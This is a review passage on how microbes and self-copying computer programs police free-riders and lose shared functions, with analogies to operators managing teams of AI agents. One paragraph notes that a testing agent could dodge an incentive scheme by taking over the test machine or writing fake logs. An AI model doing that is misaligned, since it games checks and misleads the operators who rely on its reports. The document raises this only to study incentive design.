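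Later work suggests that plants compare their partners. In experiments on peas, Westhoek and colleagues (2021) found that plants cut back resources for a mediocre strain when a better one was available, but supported it when it was the best they had. A mediocre partner can therefore persist if it has no better competitor. A free-rider might also escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with contributors if the plant responds to the nodule's total output. Similarly, an operator who sees only a team's combined result has difficulty identifying an idle agent.

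Both partners in a cooperative exchange can sanction each other. Many plants trade carbohydrates for phosphorus and other nutrients with fungi that live in their roots. *Reciprocal Rewards Stabilize Cooperation in the Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (Kiers et al., 2011) found that plants sent more carbohydrate to the fungi that supplied more nutrients, and that fungi sent more nutrients to the roots that supplied more carbohydrate. The researchers compared this to a market in which neither side can enslave the other.

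Plants do not always receive nutrients in proportion to the carbon they supply. Walder and colleagues (2012) grew flax and sorghum on a shared fungal network. Flax supplied little of the carbon but received up to 94 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered. Sorghum supplied far more carbon and received little in return, although its growth hardly suffered. If a plant can give away surplus carbon with very little harm to itself, it may gain little by enforcing a fair return.

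### Does cyanide police free-riders?

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live on casein, a milk protein, by releasing an enzyme that digests it. All the cells release a chemical signal that builds up as their numbers grow, and they make the enzyme in response, a system called quorum sensing. Mutants with a broken receptor for the signal make almost none of the enzyme but can eat the casein that other cells' enzyme has digested. When experimenters move a culture to fresh casein every day, these free-riders spread at first and then often level off at 20 to 50 per cent of the population.

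In *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015) proposed that cyanide limits the spread of free-riders. Quorum sensing makes contributors release hydrogen cyanide, and the researchers inferred that it also makes them resistant to the poison. A free-rider with a broken quorum-sensing receptor would lack this resistance. When the researchers deleted a gene needed to make cyanide, free-riders outcompeted contributors.

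Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters*, found that ammonium in the medium increased cyanide production. They started cultures with 1 per cent free-riders and followed them for seven days. Free-riders settled at about 20 per cent with ammonium, but four of five cultures collapsed without it. However, ammonium also gives the cells a nitrogen source other than casein, which makes them less dependent on the shared enzyme. That could help contributors even if cyanide had no effect.

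In *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019) tested the proposal more directly by mixing free-riders with either normal contributors or contributors that could not make cyanide. The free-riders did equally well with both, and the researchers saw no policing over three days of growth either. They could not detect any cyanide in well-aerated cultures, which they report were the conditions of the original study. When they added cyanide to separate cultures, it slowed contributors and free-riders equally, because cyanide itself switches on the most important resistance genes, with or without quorum sensing.

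A few months later, Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*. In their cultures, the cyanide dose that killed half the cells was about 470 micromolar for contributors but only 60 for free-riders. One resistance mechanism needed both cyanide and quorum sensing to switch on. When they removed it from the contributors, free-riders rose from 1 to about 50 per cent within three days, and the cultures failed after day five.

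This last result is hard to interpret. The free-riders still had the resistance genes, so they may have won because cyanide harmed the altered contributors more. But those contributors grew normally on their own, which suggests their cyanide did not harm them much.

Smith and colleagues' mixed cultures are the better test of whether cyanide affects competition, because the contributors differed only in whether they made cyanide. The two teams' measurements of how well free-riders resist cyanide still contradict each other. Smith and colleagues also suggest that free-riders may level off because contributors, being more numerous, tend to win adaptive races like those in Waite's yeast.

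Cyanide blocks respiration in many kinds of cell, so its production probably evolved to harm other species, even if it also polices free-riders. In *Quorum Sensing Protects Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Smalley, An and colleagues (2015) found that cyanide and other toxins stop a second bacterial species from exploiting the casein-digesting enzyme. Policing free-riders with a toxin that cells already make for defence takes few or no extra resources.

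### Toxins that spare contributors

Policing by toxin requires contributors to be immune and free-riders to be vulnerable. The soil bacterium *Bacillus velezensis* meets both conditions with one master regulator, Spo0A. When its cells form a biofilm, some of them make the material that holds it together. *A toxin-mediated policing system in Bacillus optimizes division of labor* (Huang, Shao et al., 2023) found that Spo0A makes these cells produce both the material and a toxin, and also makes them immune to the toxin. Under the microscope, some nearby cells that produced neither and lacked the immunity died.

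The researchers then disabled policing in two strains. One could not make the toxin, and in the other every cell was always immune. Both formed weaker biofilms with fewer cells making the shared material. They also released less of two other shared goods and were worse at resisting stress and colonising plant roots. Because both changes had similar effects, the benefit seems to come from killing vulnerable cells rather than from some other property of the toxin.

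The killed cells were genetically identical to the producers and may have been doing other useful work, so Huang and colleagues call them "cheater-like" rather than cheaters. The researchers suggest that killing only some of these cells balances the need for producers against the advantages of having different cell types. Policing here adjusts the proportion of cells in each role. An operator can similarly adjust the roles in a team of AI agents by reassigning a surplus builder to testing.

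The always-immune strain also shows how a real free-rider might evolve. A mutant that kept its immunity but stopped making the shared material would escape the penalty and save the resources used in production. Huang and colleagues compared whole communities of each strain, so they did not test whether such a mutant could invade.

Combining the public good and the toxin in one molecule makes evasion harder. *Trojan horselike T6SS effector TepC mediates both interference competition and exploitative competition* describes a bacterial protein that captures iron, which cells need, but also destroys DNA. A cell that takes up the iron poisons itself unless it is immune. Here too, a mutant that stayed immune but stopped making the protein could presumably free-ride.

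### Policing that evolved in the laboratory

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium whose cells gather into a mound when they starve, and some become spores that can survive until food returns. Manhes and Velicer (2011), in *Experimental evolution of selfish policing in social bacteria*, used a free-riding strain that did not produce a signal needed to make spores. It made few spores alone, but in mounds shared with contributors, it used their signal and turned a larger share of its cells into spores than they did.

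The researchers let contributors evolve through 20 rounds of starvation alongside this free-rider. After each round, they killed the free-riders with an antibiotic to which the contributors were resistant, and they added fresh ones from the original stock at the start of the next. According to Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011), most of the evolved populations strongly outcompeted their ancestors only when the free-rider was present, so they had adapted specifically to it. They had evolved to suppress it, and they also suppressed other free-riding strains they had never encountered.

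Manhes and Velicer call this policing selfish because the cells that do it benefit directly, which solves the problem of who bears the burden of policing. The ancestral contributors also benefited, making far more spores in a mixture with both the free-rider and the evolved cells than with the free-rider alone. But some evolved populations made fewer spores when no free-rider was present, and some could exploit their own ancestors. Selection had favoured cells that beat their competitors, whether or not those competitors contributed.

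The researchers replaced the free-rider every round, so it could not evolve a defence. The experiment shows that policing can arise, but not that it would last against a free-rider that also evolves. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, the mechanism remains unknown, though researchers suspect the evolved cells release an inhibitory substance.

### Producing only when neighbours are numerous

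Cells can also limit their losses by contributing only when it is worthwhile. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, explain why quorum sensing suits shared goods. Most of what cells release drifts away unused when they are sparse, but more of it gets used when they are crowded. By waiting for the quorum signal, cells avoid wasting resources on producing too early.

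This does little to stop free-riding, because the signal indicates how many neighbours a cell has, not whether they contribute. A mutant that ignores the signal can still use the shared product. Regulation may even help free-riders. Yan, Wang and colleagues' work on ammonium drew on earlier evidence that each contributor makes more of the shared products when free-riders are present. The same problem could arise among AI agents if careful testers responded to a rise in missed bugs by testing more, which would leave careless testers with even less to do.

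### Tying the good to a private benefit

Quorum sensing can limit free-riding if it also controls something that benefits only the cell that makes it. Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg showed this in 2012 with *P. aeruginosa*. Quorum sensing switches on both the shared enzyme that digests casein and an enzyme that stays inside the cell and lets it feed on adenosine, one of the building blocks of RNA. A mutant with a broken receptor avoids the burden of making the shared enzyme but loses most of its ability to use adenosine. When the medium contained both foods, these free-riders stayed much rarer than on casein alone.

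As with the private share in the linear shared-good game, contributors do better than free-riders when their private benefit exceeds what they give up by contributing, even if nobody detects or punishes free-riders.

Critics offered the simpler explanation that the bacteria had switched to living on adenosine and no longer depended on the shared enzyme. Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, therefore followed the competition hour by hour. On casein alone, free-riders rose from 1 to 24 per cent in a day. With adenosine added, they did not spread, whether they started at 1 or 10 per cent.

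The team also tested a strain that had adapted to adenosine and carried ten copies of the relevant genes. Its free-riding version grew as well on adenosine as its parent when each grew alone, but lost ground when the two grew together. Feng and colleagues conclude that a preference for adenosine is unlikely to explain the results. A lost private benefit does not explain this strain's result either, because the free-rider had no trouble using adenosine. The team does not know why it lost ground.

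Mutations can also break the tie. Suppose contributing lowers fitness by 2 and the private benefit raises it by 3, for a net gain of 1. A mutant that controls its private enzyme separately can use it whenever adenosine is available, even when neighbours are few, which might raise the benefit to 3.5. This mutant still contributes and replaces the original type. A descendant can then stop contributing and keep the 3.5 without losing the 2. Schuster and colleagues conclude that such ties did not evolve to control free-riding, and that they last only if joint control is useful for some other reason. Smith and colleagues' finding that cyanide resistance was already under separate control fits this argument.

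### Information, cost and evasion

| Mechanism | Information it needs | Main cost | How a free-rider can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host sanctions | What each partner supplies | Monitoring, partly repaid by what the host withholds | Share a nodule with contributors, or have no better competitor |
| Toxin with immunity | None about individuals, because the toxin reaches everyone nearby | Making the toxin and the immunity | Keep the immunity and stop contributing |
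| Quorum sensing | How many neighbours there are | Making the signal | Ignore the signal but use the good |
| Tied private benefit | None | Little, if the benefit is worth having anyway | Get the benefit through a separate control |

Spatial exclusion, as in the yeast communities on gel, also needs no information about individuals, but it fails when something mixes the cells.

An operator of AI agents can use any of these mechanisms and can often make them harder to evade. For example, the operator could withhold the logs a testing agent needs for its next task until the tests have run on a machine the agent does not control. The agent then gets a private benefit (the logs) only by providing a shared good (the tests), unless it gains access to the machine, obtains the logs elsewhere, or writes the logs itself and fakes them.

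Sanctions take more work, because someone has to measure each agent's contribution and the penalty has to have an effect. Withholding oxygen from rhizobia directly reduces their numbers, but a low score matters only if the operator acts on it or the agent sees it and changes its behaviour. Even removing an agent achieves little if its owner can enter it again under a new name. Agents can also enforce cooperation among themselves, and later sections cover agents that punished each other in games and agents that reported cheating.

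## Lost functions in evolving and natural microbes

A microbe may lose the ability to make a substance for several reasons. Its neighbours may make enough for both, so a mutant saves resources by using theirs. Its surroundings may supply the substance or make it unnecessary, so the ability goes unused. Or the loss may spread by chance in a small population without helping any cell. The reason affects how long the arrangement can last, because a mutant that relies on its neighbours does badly when they become scarce, while one with a steady outside supply can do without them.

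### Evolving dependence on amino acids

D’Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, kept eight populations of *E. coli* in a medium with all 20 amino acids and eight in the same medium without them. The ancestral bacteria could make every amino acid. Each day the researchers moved about 1,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where they multiplied to about a million, which takes ten generations. At intervals they tested 1,000 colonies from each population for auxotrophs. The fed populations gave these results:

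| Generation | Populations with auxotrophs | Auxotrophs' share in those populations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0 of 8 | none |
| 1,000 | 4 of 8 | 0.8–2.5% |
| 1,500 | 2 of 8 | 5.7–20% |
| 2,000 | 6 of 8 | 0.6–7.5% |

Auxotrophs remained a minority throughout, but by generation 2,000 they needed ten amino acids on average, and some needed all 20. Auxotrophs also appeared in three of the eight unfed populations, where they reached 1 to 2 per cent of the population. These needed only one or two amino acids on average, which they must have got from other cells.

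Auxotrophs from the fed populations outcompeted the ancestor when amino acids were present and lost to it when they were absent. Their advantage may not have come from the lost function, because cells from the same populations that could still make every amino acid also outcompeted the ancestor. Cells accumulate many mutations over two thousand generations, and any of them might be responsible. D'Souza and Kost therefore put 13 mutations found only in auxotrophs into the ancestor one at a time. About half turned it into an auxotroph, and four of these clearly raised its fitness when amino acids were available, so selection could favour the loss itself. The others may have helped only in combination, or spread because they shared a genome with a useful mutation.

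Each type did better when it was rare, which kept the auxotrophs from taking over. When the researchers mixed the two types at 1:100 or 100:1, the rare one increased, with or without added amino acids. Auxotrophs started growing sooner and seem to have used up the free amino acids first, then lived on what the other cells released. Beside partners from their own population, they grew as well without added amino acids as they did alone with a full supply. Those from the fed populations generally grew less well beside the ancestor, which suggests that one or both types had adapted to the other.

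This is stable coexistence, but it falls short of division of labour because the experiment did not show that the auxotrophs gave their neighbours anything in return. Pande and colleagues built a two-way version in 2014. According to *Beyond 16S rRNA Community Profiling*, deleting complementary amino-acid genes from two *E. coli* strains raised their fitness when they grew together. Mutual dependence can therefore benefit both strains once it exists, but evolution in the fed flasks mostly produced cells that took from self-sufficient neighbours.

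### Sharing protection from a poison

Some microbes besides *Prochlorococcus* can rely on others to break down hydrogen peroxide. Two enzymes account for over 95 per cent of *E. coli*'s capacity to break it down, and cells that have them can protect cells that don't, as *Caenorhabditis elegans processes sensory information to choose between freeloading and self-defense strategies* explains. The same kind of protection occurs between two species in human dental plaque.

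Morris, Papoulis and Lenski reported in 2014 that evolving bacteria could coexist around a shared protective function of this kind. The likely reason is that bacteria no longer benefit from losing the function once few others still protect them.

In *Labour sharing promotes coexistence in atrazine degrading bacterial communities*, Billet, Devers and colleagues (2019) saw a similar dependence arise through gene loss. They grew several species together in a liquid containing the herbicide atrazine. Some species lost genes for degrading atrazine and came to rely on others that had kept theirs, and the species coexisted.

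Microbial mutants that lose detoxification seem to persist better than those that lose amino-acid production. Schakel, Fritts and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant*, point out that spontaneous mutants relying on others for detoxification appeared stable in earlier experiments, while amino-acid auxotrophs were transient. They suggest that the difference depends on how much of the benefit a cell keeps. A cell uses most of the amino acids it makes before they can escape, but it shares the benefit of detoxifying its surroundings with its neighbours.

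### When losing a function does not pay

Nitrogen fixation seems like a function that microbes would benefit from losing. Converting one molecule of nitrogen gas into ammonium, which cells can use, takes 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and some of the ammonium leaks out. Schakel and colleagues tested this idea by pairing a mutant of *Rhodopseudomonas palustris* that releases ammonium with two versions of *Vibrio natriegens*. The ancestral version fixed its own nitrogen, while an engineered mutant depended on its partner for nitrogen.

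A standard formula for growth on a nutrient explains why the mutant struggled:

growth rate = μ · S/(S + K)

Here μ is the growth rate when the nutrient is plentiful, S is the nutrient's concentration, and K is the concentration that gives half of μ. The mutant's μ on ammonium is 0.43 per hour, compared with 0.25 for the ancestor on nitrogen gas. But the mixed culture contains only about 2 micromoles of ammonium per litre, and K for ammonium is 10, so the mutant grows at about 0.07 per hour. Nitrogen gas is abundant (S is 622 and K is 100), so the ancestor grows at about 0.22. If the saved energy raised the mutant's μ by another 30 per cent, the mutant would still grow at only 0.09.

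In shaken cultures, the ancestor outcompeted the mutant regardless of their starting proportions. Simulations suggested that the mutant would need a maximum growth rate eight times the ancestor's to compete. If the bacteria had made ammonium outside their cells, where all cells had equal access to it, a modest growth advantage would have been enough.

The mutant did persist when the researchers kept it away from its ancestor. They injected the mutant and its partner on one side of a vial of soft gel and the ancestor on the other. After six days, the results suggested a stable mixture in which the mutant made up about 77 per cent of the *Vibrio*. When they put the partner beside the ancestor instead, the figure was 7 per cent. In simulations, the mutant increased even if losing the function gave it no growth advantage, because the ancestor was not there to eat its glucose. In nature, however,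 a new mutant starts beside its ancestor and would first have to get away from it.

Leaked amino acids can be just as scarce. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, *E. coli* auxotrophs living among normal cells grew at 0.23 per hour, compared with 0.70 for the normal cells. With added amino acids, the auxotrophs grew faster than the normal cells, at 0.90 per hour compared with 0.84. Without added amino acids, normal cells would have had to leak about 25 times as much for the auxotrophs to outgrow them.

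Different conditions may explain why D'Souza and Kost's auxotrophs could nevertheless increase from rarity without added amino acids. Their auxotrophs had evolved alongside their partners for hundreds of generations, and their cultures ran short of food every day, which can make cells release more. The cells in the imaging study were newly engineered and grew steadily in flowing medium.

A reliable supply of a compound can even keep microbes from losing the ability to make it. Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, grew *R. palustris* and *E. coli* together and separately for 650 to 803 generations, with ten populations of each kind. *R. palustris* releases adenine, which takes *E. coli* a lot of energy to make, so the researchers expected *E. coli* to stop making it. None of the 40 *E. coli*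 isolates tested from the mixed cultures had stopped, while four of the 40 from cultures of *E. coli* alone had, for reasons that remain unclear.

*E. coli* seems to have kept the ability to make adenine because it was already using it less. In the mixed cultures, activity of one gene for making adenine was 20 per cent of its level in *E. coli* grown alone. Most of a gene's burden comes from using it, so deleting this one would have helped little, and a mutant without it gained no advantage in direct competition. An AI agent that keeps a testing tool but calls it only when no tester is available would likewise gain little from losing the tool.

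### Telling exploitation, disuse and chance apart

Long infections let researchers follow losses of function outside the laboratory. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live for years in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where it often stops making siderophores, the molecules it uses to capture iron. Non-producers might be exploiting producers, since any cell with the right receptor can take up a siderophore and its iron. Or the lung might contain enough iron in other forms to make siderophores unnecessary.

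Production and uptake depend on different genes, which makes a test possible:

| Cause of the loss | Do producers need to be nearby? | What should happen to the receptor? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Yes | Cells keep it while producers remain |
| Disuse | No | Cells can lose it at any time |
| Chance | No | Its loss follows no particular order |

In *Long-term social dynamics drive loss of function in pathogenic bacteria* (2015), Andersen and colleagues applied this reasoning to bacteria from patients. Bacteria that had stopped making siderophores kept the receptor while producers were still present and lost it only after the producers had disappeared. Disuse alone would not explain why the loss depended on whether producers were present. The evidence still rests on the timing of these losses, because no one can rerun a patient's infection without the producers.

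Exploitation removed the siderophore producers, which left the receptor unused, so one cause of loss led to another. A researcher who sampled only the end of such an infection would find bacteria with neither siderophores nor receptors and might reasonably attribute both losses to disuse.

The receptor test does not work for every function. A cell that has to take up an amino acid keeps its uptake system whether the amino acid comes from a neighbour or from the surroundings. Cystic fibrosis mucus is rich in amino acids, and both auxotrophs and self-sufficient strains live in it. To find out what supports these auxotrophs, researchers would have to grow them with and without their neighbours, at the amino-acid levels found in the lung.

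Putting the same mutation into the ancestor can help show whether a loss spread by selection or by chance. If it spread by selection, the mutation should usually make the ancestor fitter in the conditions where the loss occurred, whereas a mutation that spread by chance should not. Selection should also tend to make independent populations lose the same functions. D'Souza and Kost's experiment partly meets both expectations for selection. Four of their mutations raised fitness when amino acids were available, and the populations that evolved auxotrophs by generation 2,000 had largely lost the same abilities.

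Losing a function can benefit a microbe for reasons that have nothing to do with sharing. In one of Chuang and colleagues' *E. coli* strains, an unrelated defect made adenine toxic, and breaking the pathway that makes adenine relieved the poisoning. The resulting mutants had stopped making something their partner supplied, but the resources this saved were probably not the reason they spread.

### Insects and their bacteria

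The case for chance as a cause of lost functions is strongest in bacteria that live inside insects and pass from mother to offspring. The bacterium *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for well over 100 million years and makes amino acids that are scarce in the plant sap the aphids eat. It has kept only a small part of its free-living ancestors' genome. In a 2015 review, *Heritable symbiosis*, Bennett and Moran described such partnerships as an "evolutionary rabbit hole", in which host and symbiont come to depend on each other irreversibly while harmful mutations keep building up in the symbiont.

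Small populations explain much of this. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a mutation's effect on fitness is smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective size of the population. In a population of a million, selection can act on a fitness difference of one part in a million. If only ten cells founded each new generation of symbionts, chance would outweigh many differences of several per cent. Symbionts also seldom exchange genes, so a lineage has few ways to lose a harmful mutation once every cell carries it. According to D'Souza and Kost, laboratory populations that were repeatedly reduced to a single cell have ended up with much smaller genomes.

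D'Souza and Kost nevertheless think selection may contribute. They cite evidence that about 1,000 bacteria usually pass from one insect to the next, roughly the number they transferred each day in their experiment. If the inside of an insect cell is as rich in nutrients as their medium, losing a function could be an advantage there too. This might explain the loss of functions the host supplies, but not damage to functions that both partners still need.

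### How common is dependence in nature?

The largest survey so far suggests that dependence is common in soil. *Obligate cross-feeding of metabolites is common in soil microbial communities* (Yousif, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2026) tested 6,931 bacterial isolates from 27 communities. Up to half the members of a community could not grow without added amino acids, vitamins or nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA). Half was the upper limit, although Analytik NEWS's report, *How soil bacteria provide nutrients to one another* (2026), gives the proportion as "about half". In 73 per cent of cases, the dependent bacteria needed more than one amino acid.

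Yousif and colleagues also grew auxotrophs with other strains and found that these strains could supply the missing nutrients. This shows that exchange is possible and strengthens the case that it happens in the soil, but it doesn't show why the auxotrophs lost their abilities. In 62 sequenced strains, auxotrophy was associated with a build-up of insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and can disable a gene by landing in it. A disabled gene might spread because its loss saves resources, or persist because the soil supplies the nutrient and nothing removes the damage. Kost, who led the study, considers the results support for the Black Queen hypothesis, but disuse and chance could also explain them.

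Other surveys give very different figures. *Low Levels of Amino Acid Auxotrophy Among Environmental Pseudomonas Isolates* found a single auxotroph among 315 strains from eight pond and eight soil communities. *Vitamin auxotrophies shape microbial community assembly on model marine particles* found that almost a third of 150 isolates needed a vitamin. These results can all be right, since the first survey covered a single group of bacteria and the second a different kind of nutrient, but it means no single percentage describes how dependent microbes are.

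Each way of counting has its own bias. A survey of isolates misses bacteria that grow only alongside other microbes. Pacheco-Valenciana, Tausch and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial model communities exhibit widespread metabolic interdependencies*, cultured some of these by growing small mixed communities from diluted samples, and obtained abundant species that no one had cultivated before. Reading genomes doesn't require growing anything, but it can miss auxotrophs whose genes are intact but switched off. Most of D'Souza and Kost's auxotrophs seem to have been of this kind, since only one of the eight they sequenced had lost genes for making an amino acid.

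Even an accurate count doesn't show where the nutrients come from. Viruses kill an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of marine bacteria every day, and the burst cells release their contents. By the marine study's calculations, two strains that need vitamin B7 could reach over 90 per cent of their top growth rate on what living neighbours secrete, but under 10 per cent on what dead cells release. Dead cells are a more important source of vitamins that cells hold in large amounts. A microbe that gets its nutrients from dead cells depends on its community, but no living partner is supplying them.

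A survey also cannot show how a dependence began. Researchers long assumed that bacteria living on organic carbon protected *Prochlorococcus* when it lost its defence against peroxide. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that competing photosynthetic microbes protect it too, but whether they did so at the time of the loss is, in the paper's words, "impossible to answer". The stability of a dependence is easier to study, but it takes repeated samples. In one of D'Souza and Kost's fed populations, auxotrophs made up 5.7 per cent of the cells at generation 1,500 and were undetectable at generation 2,000, so a single sample could have shown them as either present or absent, depending on when it was taken.

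### Can lost functions come back?

Self-sufficient cells remained in that population and replaced the auxotrophs, so the population in effect recovered its lost functions without any auxotroph repairing itself. This kind of recovery is quick, but it requires some members to have kept the ability.

A lineage can also recover a function if the genes for it are still intact. Chuang and colleagues' *R. palustris* started with a mutation that kept its system for using hydrogen switched off. In the populations that grew alone, new mutations broke the switch, and the cells could use hydrogen again. Seven of the ten populations contained the same small deletion. When the researchers put it into the ancestor, hydrogen stopped accumulating. No such mutants spread in the mixed cultures, possibly because food was left over at the end of each week, so the extra energy source was worth less.

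A deleted gene is harder to compensate for. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* describes an earlier screen of 62 *E. coli* strains, each missing one gene needed to make amino acids. In 11 of them, many extra copies of another gene restored growth. The researchers supplied those copies, so the screen did not show how often spontaneous mutations would do the same.

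The remaining way to regain a lost function is to acquire a working gene from a neighbour, but transfer can also replace a working gene with a broken one. Both can happen in the simulations of gene loss in *Interaction range of common goods shapes Black Queen dynamics* (Fullmer, van Dijk and Takeuchi, 2024). A symbiont sealed inside insect cells seldom meets a donor. Some insects have instead acquired a second symbiont or replaced the old one, which restores the function to the insect but not to the bacterium that lost it.

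## Computer simulations: self-copying programs and learning agents

Biologists who evolve microbes cannot switch off mutation, and in Waite's yeast, mutations unrelated to sharing decided most of the contests. In a computer simulation, researchers can stop mutation, repeat a contest and read the full code of every competitor. But they also write the rules for what each competitor can do and what it gains, and those rules partly determine any result.

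### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copied themselves. Its memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with one hand-written program that was 80 instructions long. Each program had its own simulated processor, which ran in short turns. Once memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. Random changes to the code acted as mutations. Programs could not overwrite each other's memory, but they could run each other's code.

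To reproduce, the ancestor found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their addresses to get its length, reserved that much free memory and ran its copying routine. A mutation in a single instruction could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and made a daughter of that length, which had no copying routine. When the daughter called the routine, the system searched the surrounding memory for a matching marker, and the daughter ran a neighbour's routine.

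Ray called these programs parasites. They were free-riders, because they used other programs' copying code and so had fewer instructions of their own to copy. They were also dependent, because they could not reproduce alone. A single mutation made them both free-riding and dependent, much as losing one enzyme would have done to an ancestor of *Prochlorococcus*.

Parasites ran a neighbour's code without using it up, so they harmed their hosts only by competing with them for memory. As parasites became common, hosts became scarce, and many parasites had no host within the search distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions. Failed searches counted as errors, so these parasites were deleted sooner, and the hosts recovered. Hosts and parasites could coexist indefinitely in repeating cycles.

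In runs with mutation, new types evolved that could resist or exploit the existing ones:

| Length in instructions | How it copied itself | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | With its own code, while resisting 45-instruction parasites | Dominated for long periods |
| 51 | With neighbours' code, including that of a resistant type | Coexisted with that type in repeating cycles |
| 80 | With its own code and the processors of parasites | Drove parasites extinct |
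| 61 | Only beside similar programs, which passed control to each other | Dominated until free-riders invaded |
| 27 | By sitting between the 61-instruction programs and capturing control | Invaded them |

The new 80-instruction type's behaviour resembles the selfish policing that Manhes and Velicer saw in bacteria. When a parasite ran an 80-instruction program's copying code, the program kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself instead. Once the parasites were gone, most of the remaining programs were close relatives, which Ray thinks allowed the cooperative 61-instruction type to evolve. But relatedness did not protect that type from a free-rider that could sit between two cooperators.

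Parasites also helped preserve variety. Ray started one community with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same community, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

Ray had to build two-way dependence by hand, by splitting the ancestor into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce only together. He did not know whether such a pair had ever evolved on its own. Tierra therefore shows that dependence can evolve easily from free-riding, but it does not show that division of labour can evolve that way.

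### When switching tasks is costly

Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) used a later system of self-copying programs, called Avida, in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*. Goldsby (2011) explains the set-up in *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*. Groups of genetically identical programs earned resources by performing nine logic tasks, each with its own limited supply. A group reproduced when it had collected 500 units. A group that did only one task took about 600 time steps to reach that total because its supply ran low. Groups therefore gained by doing a variety of tasks, with either generalists or specialists.

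The researchers then added a performance penalty each time a program changed tasks. The higher the penalty, the more the groups evolved division of labour. Members coordinated by sending messages, using their positions or splitting tasks into parts. When the penalty was high, many members could no longer perform tasks in isolation. These results fit the theory that specialisation is beneficial when tasks interfere with each other. The dependence evolved alongside an efficient division of labour rather than through exploitation.

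Free-riding had little chance to spread, because the members of each group were identical and reproduced as a group. Goldsby's thesis also describes groups of genetically different programs, in which individuals competed with one another. When whole groups also competed, the groups generally evolved as many roles as the experiment rewarded, which ranged from two to 20. Without competition between groups, they averaged barely more than one role, and the best reached seven.

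In a related experiment with five tasks, Goldsby switched off mutation after 50,000 time steps and ran the simulation for another 10,000. The groups performed at least as well as before, so the mix of roles did not depend on new mutations. Together, these results suggest that copying whole teams of AI agents, besides discouraging free-riding, could preserve their mix of roles.

### Programs that evolve how they copy themselves

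In Avida, the researchers decided how groups reproduced. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, let programs evolve both their behaviour towards partners and their method of copying. They started with 16,384 programs, each 32 random bytes in a modified machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Programs that could copy themselves then emerged.

In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy on top of what it has saved, up to a limit of 255. The system joins it to a partner in a 64-byte loop, and both programs run and can access the whole loop. Each instruction uses one unit of energy. A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so the program with more energy runs faster. To reproduce, a program must overwrite its partner's half of the loop with its own code. The system then cuts the loop in two.

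One instruction lets a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of what it takes is lost. Suppose that a theft takes 16 units and that copying uses 11, the least the researchers could manage in a hand-written program. A program's energy then changes as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

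This is a prisoner's dilemma. Stealing remained uncommon, whether the size of each theft was fixed or could evolve, although partners met at random and could not remember past encounters. Standard theory predicts that stealing will take over under those conditions.

"Cooperation" here means only that a program does not steal. Cooperative programs still overwrite their partners, and they make nothing for others to use. The experiment is therefore about restraint in using a shared resource, not division of labour.

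Jha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that stealing wastes the energy that the thief needs to copy itself. By their approximate calculation, a thief runs out before it finishes copying if

2ε < L · [1 + (1 − α)δ]

Here ε is the energy each program receives, L is the number of copying steps, δ is the average amount stolen per step, and α is the fraction the thief keeps. With the values above, the limit is about 17 units per step. In runs without mutation, stealing did fall sharply when the amount rose from 16 to 32.

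But starvation cannot be the whole explanation. In another set of runs, the researchers varied the fraction that thieves kept. The formula gives a limit of about 4.5 units when thieves keep 25 per cent and 67 units when they keep 95 per cent, so they should have made up a much larger share of the population in the second case. They averaged 21 per cent of the population in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

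The other explanation concerns the order of events. The researchers tested it in a simpler model, in which programs with more energy are more likely to copy themselves and mutual stealing drains energy:

| Order of events | Which type takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, use the new energy levels to choose which program copies itself, copy | Thieves |
| Use the old energy levels to choose, interact, copy | Non-thieves |
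| Use the old energy levels to choose, copy, interact | Non-thieves |

In the first case, a thief can use what it has just stolen to reproduce. In the second, the theft comes too late to affect who reproduces in that encounter. In the third, the copy replaces the partner before the interaction, so thieves interact only with thieves. Assortment is therefore complete, even though partners meet at random.

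When the order could evolve too, non-thieves took over if mutual stealing reduced total energy or left it unchanged. They kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual stealing increased total energy.

An operator who scores AI agents after each task and copies the highest scorers is using the first order, the one that favours thieves.

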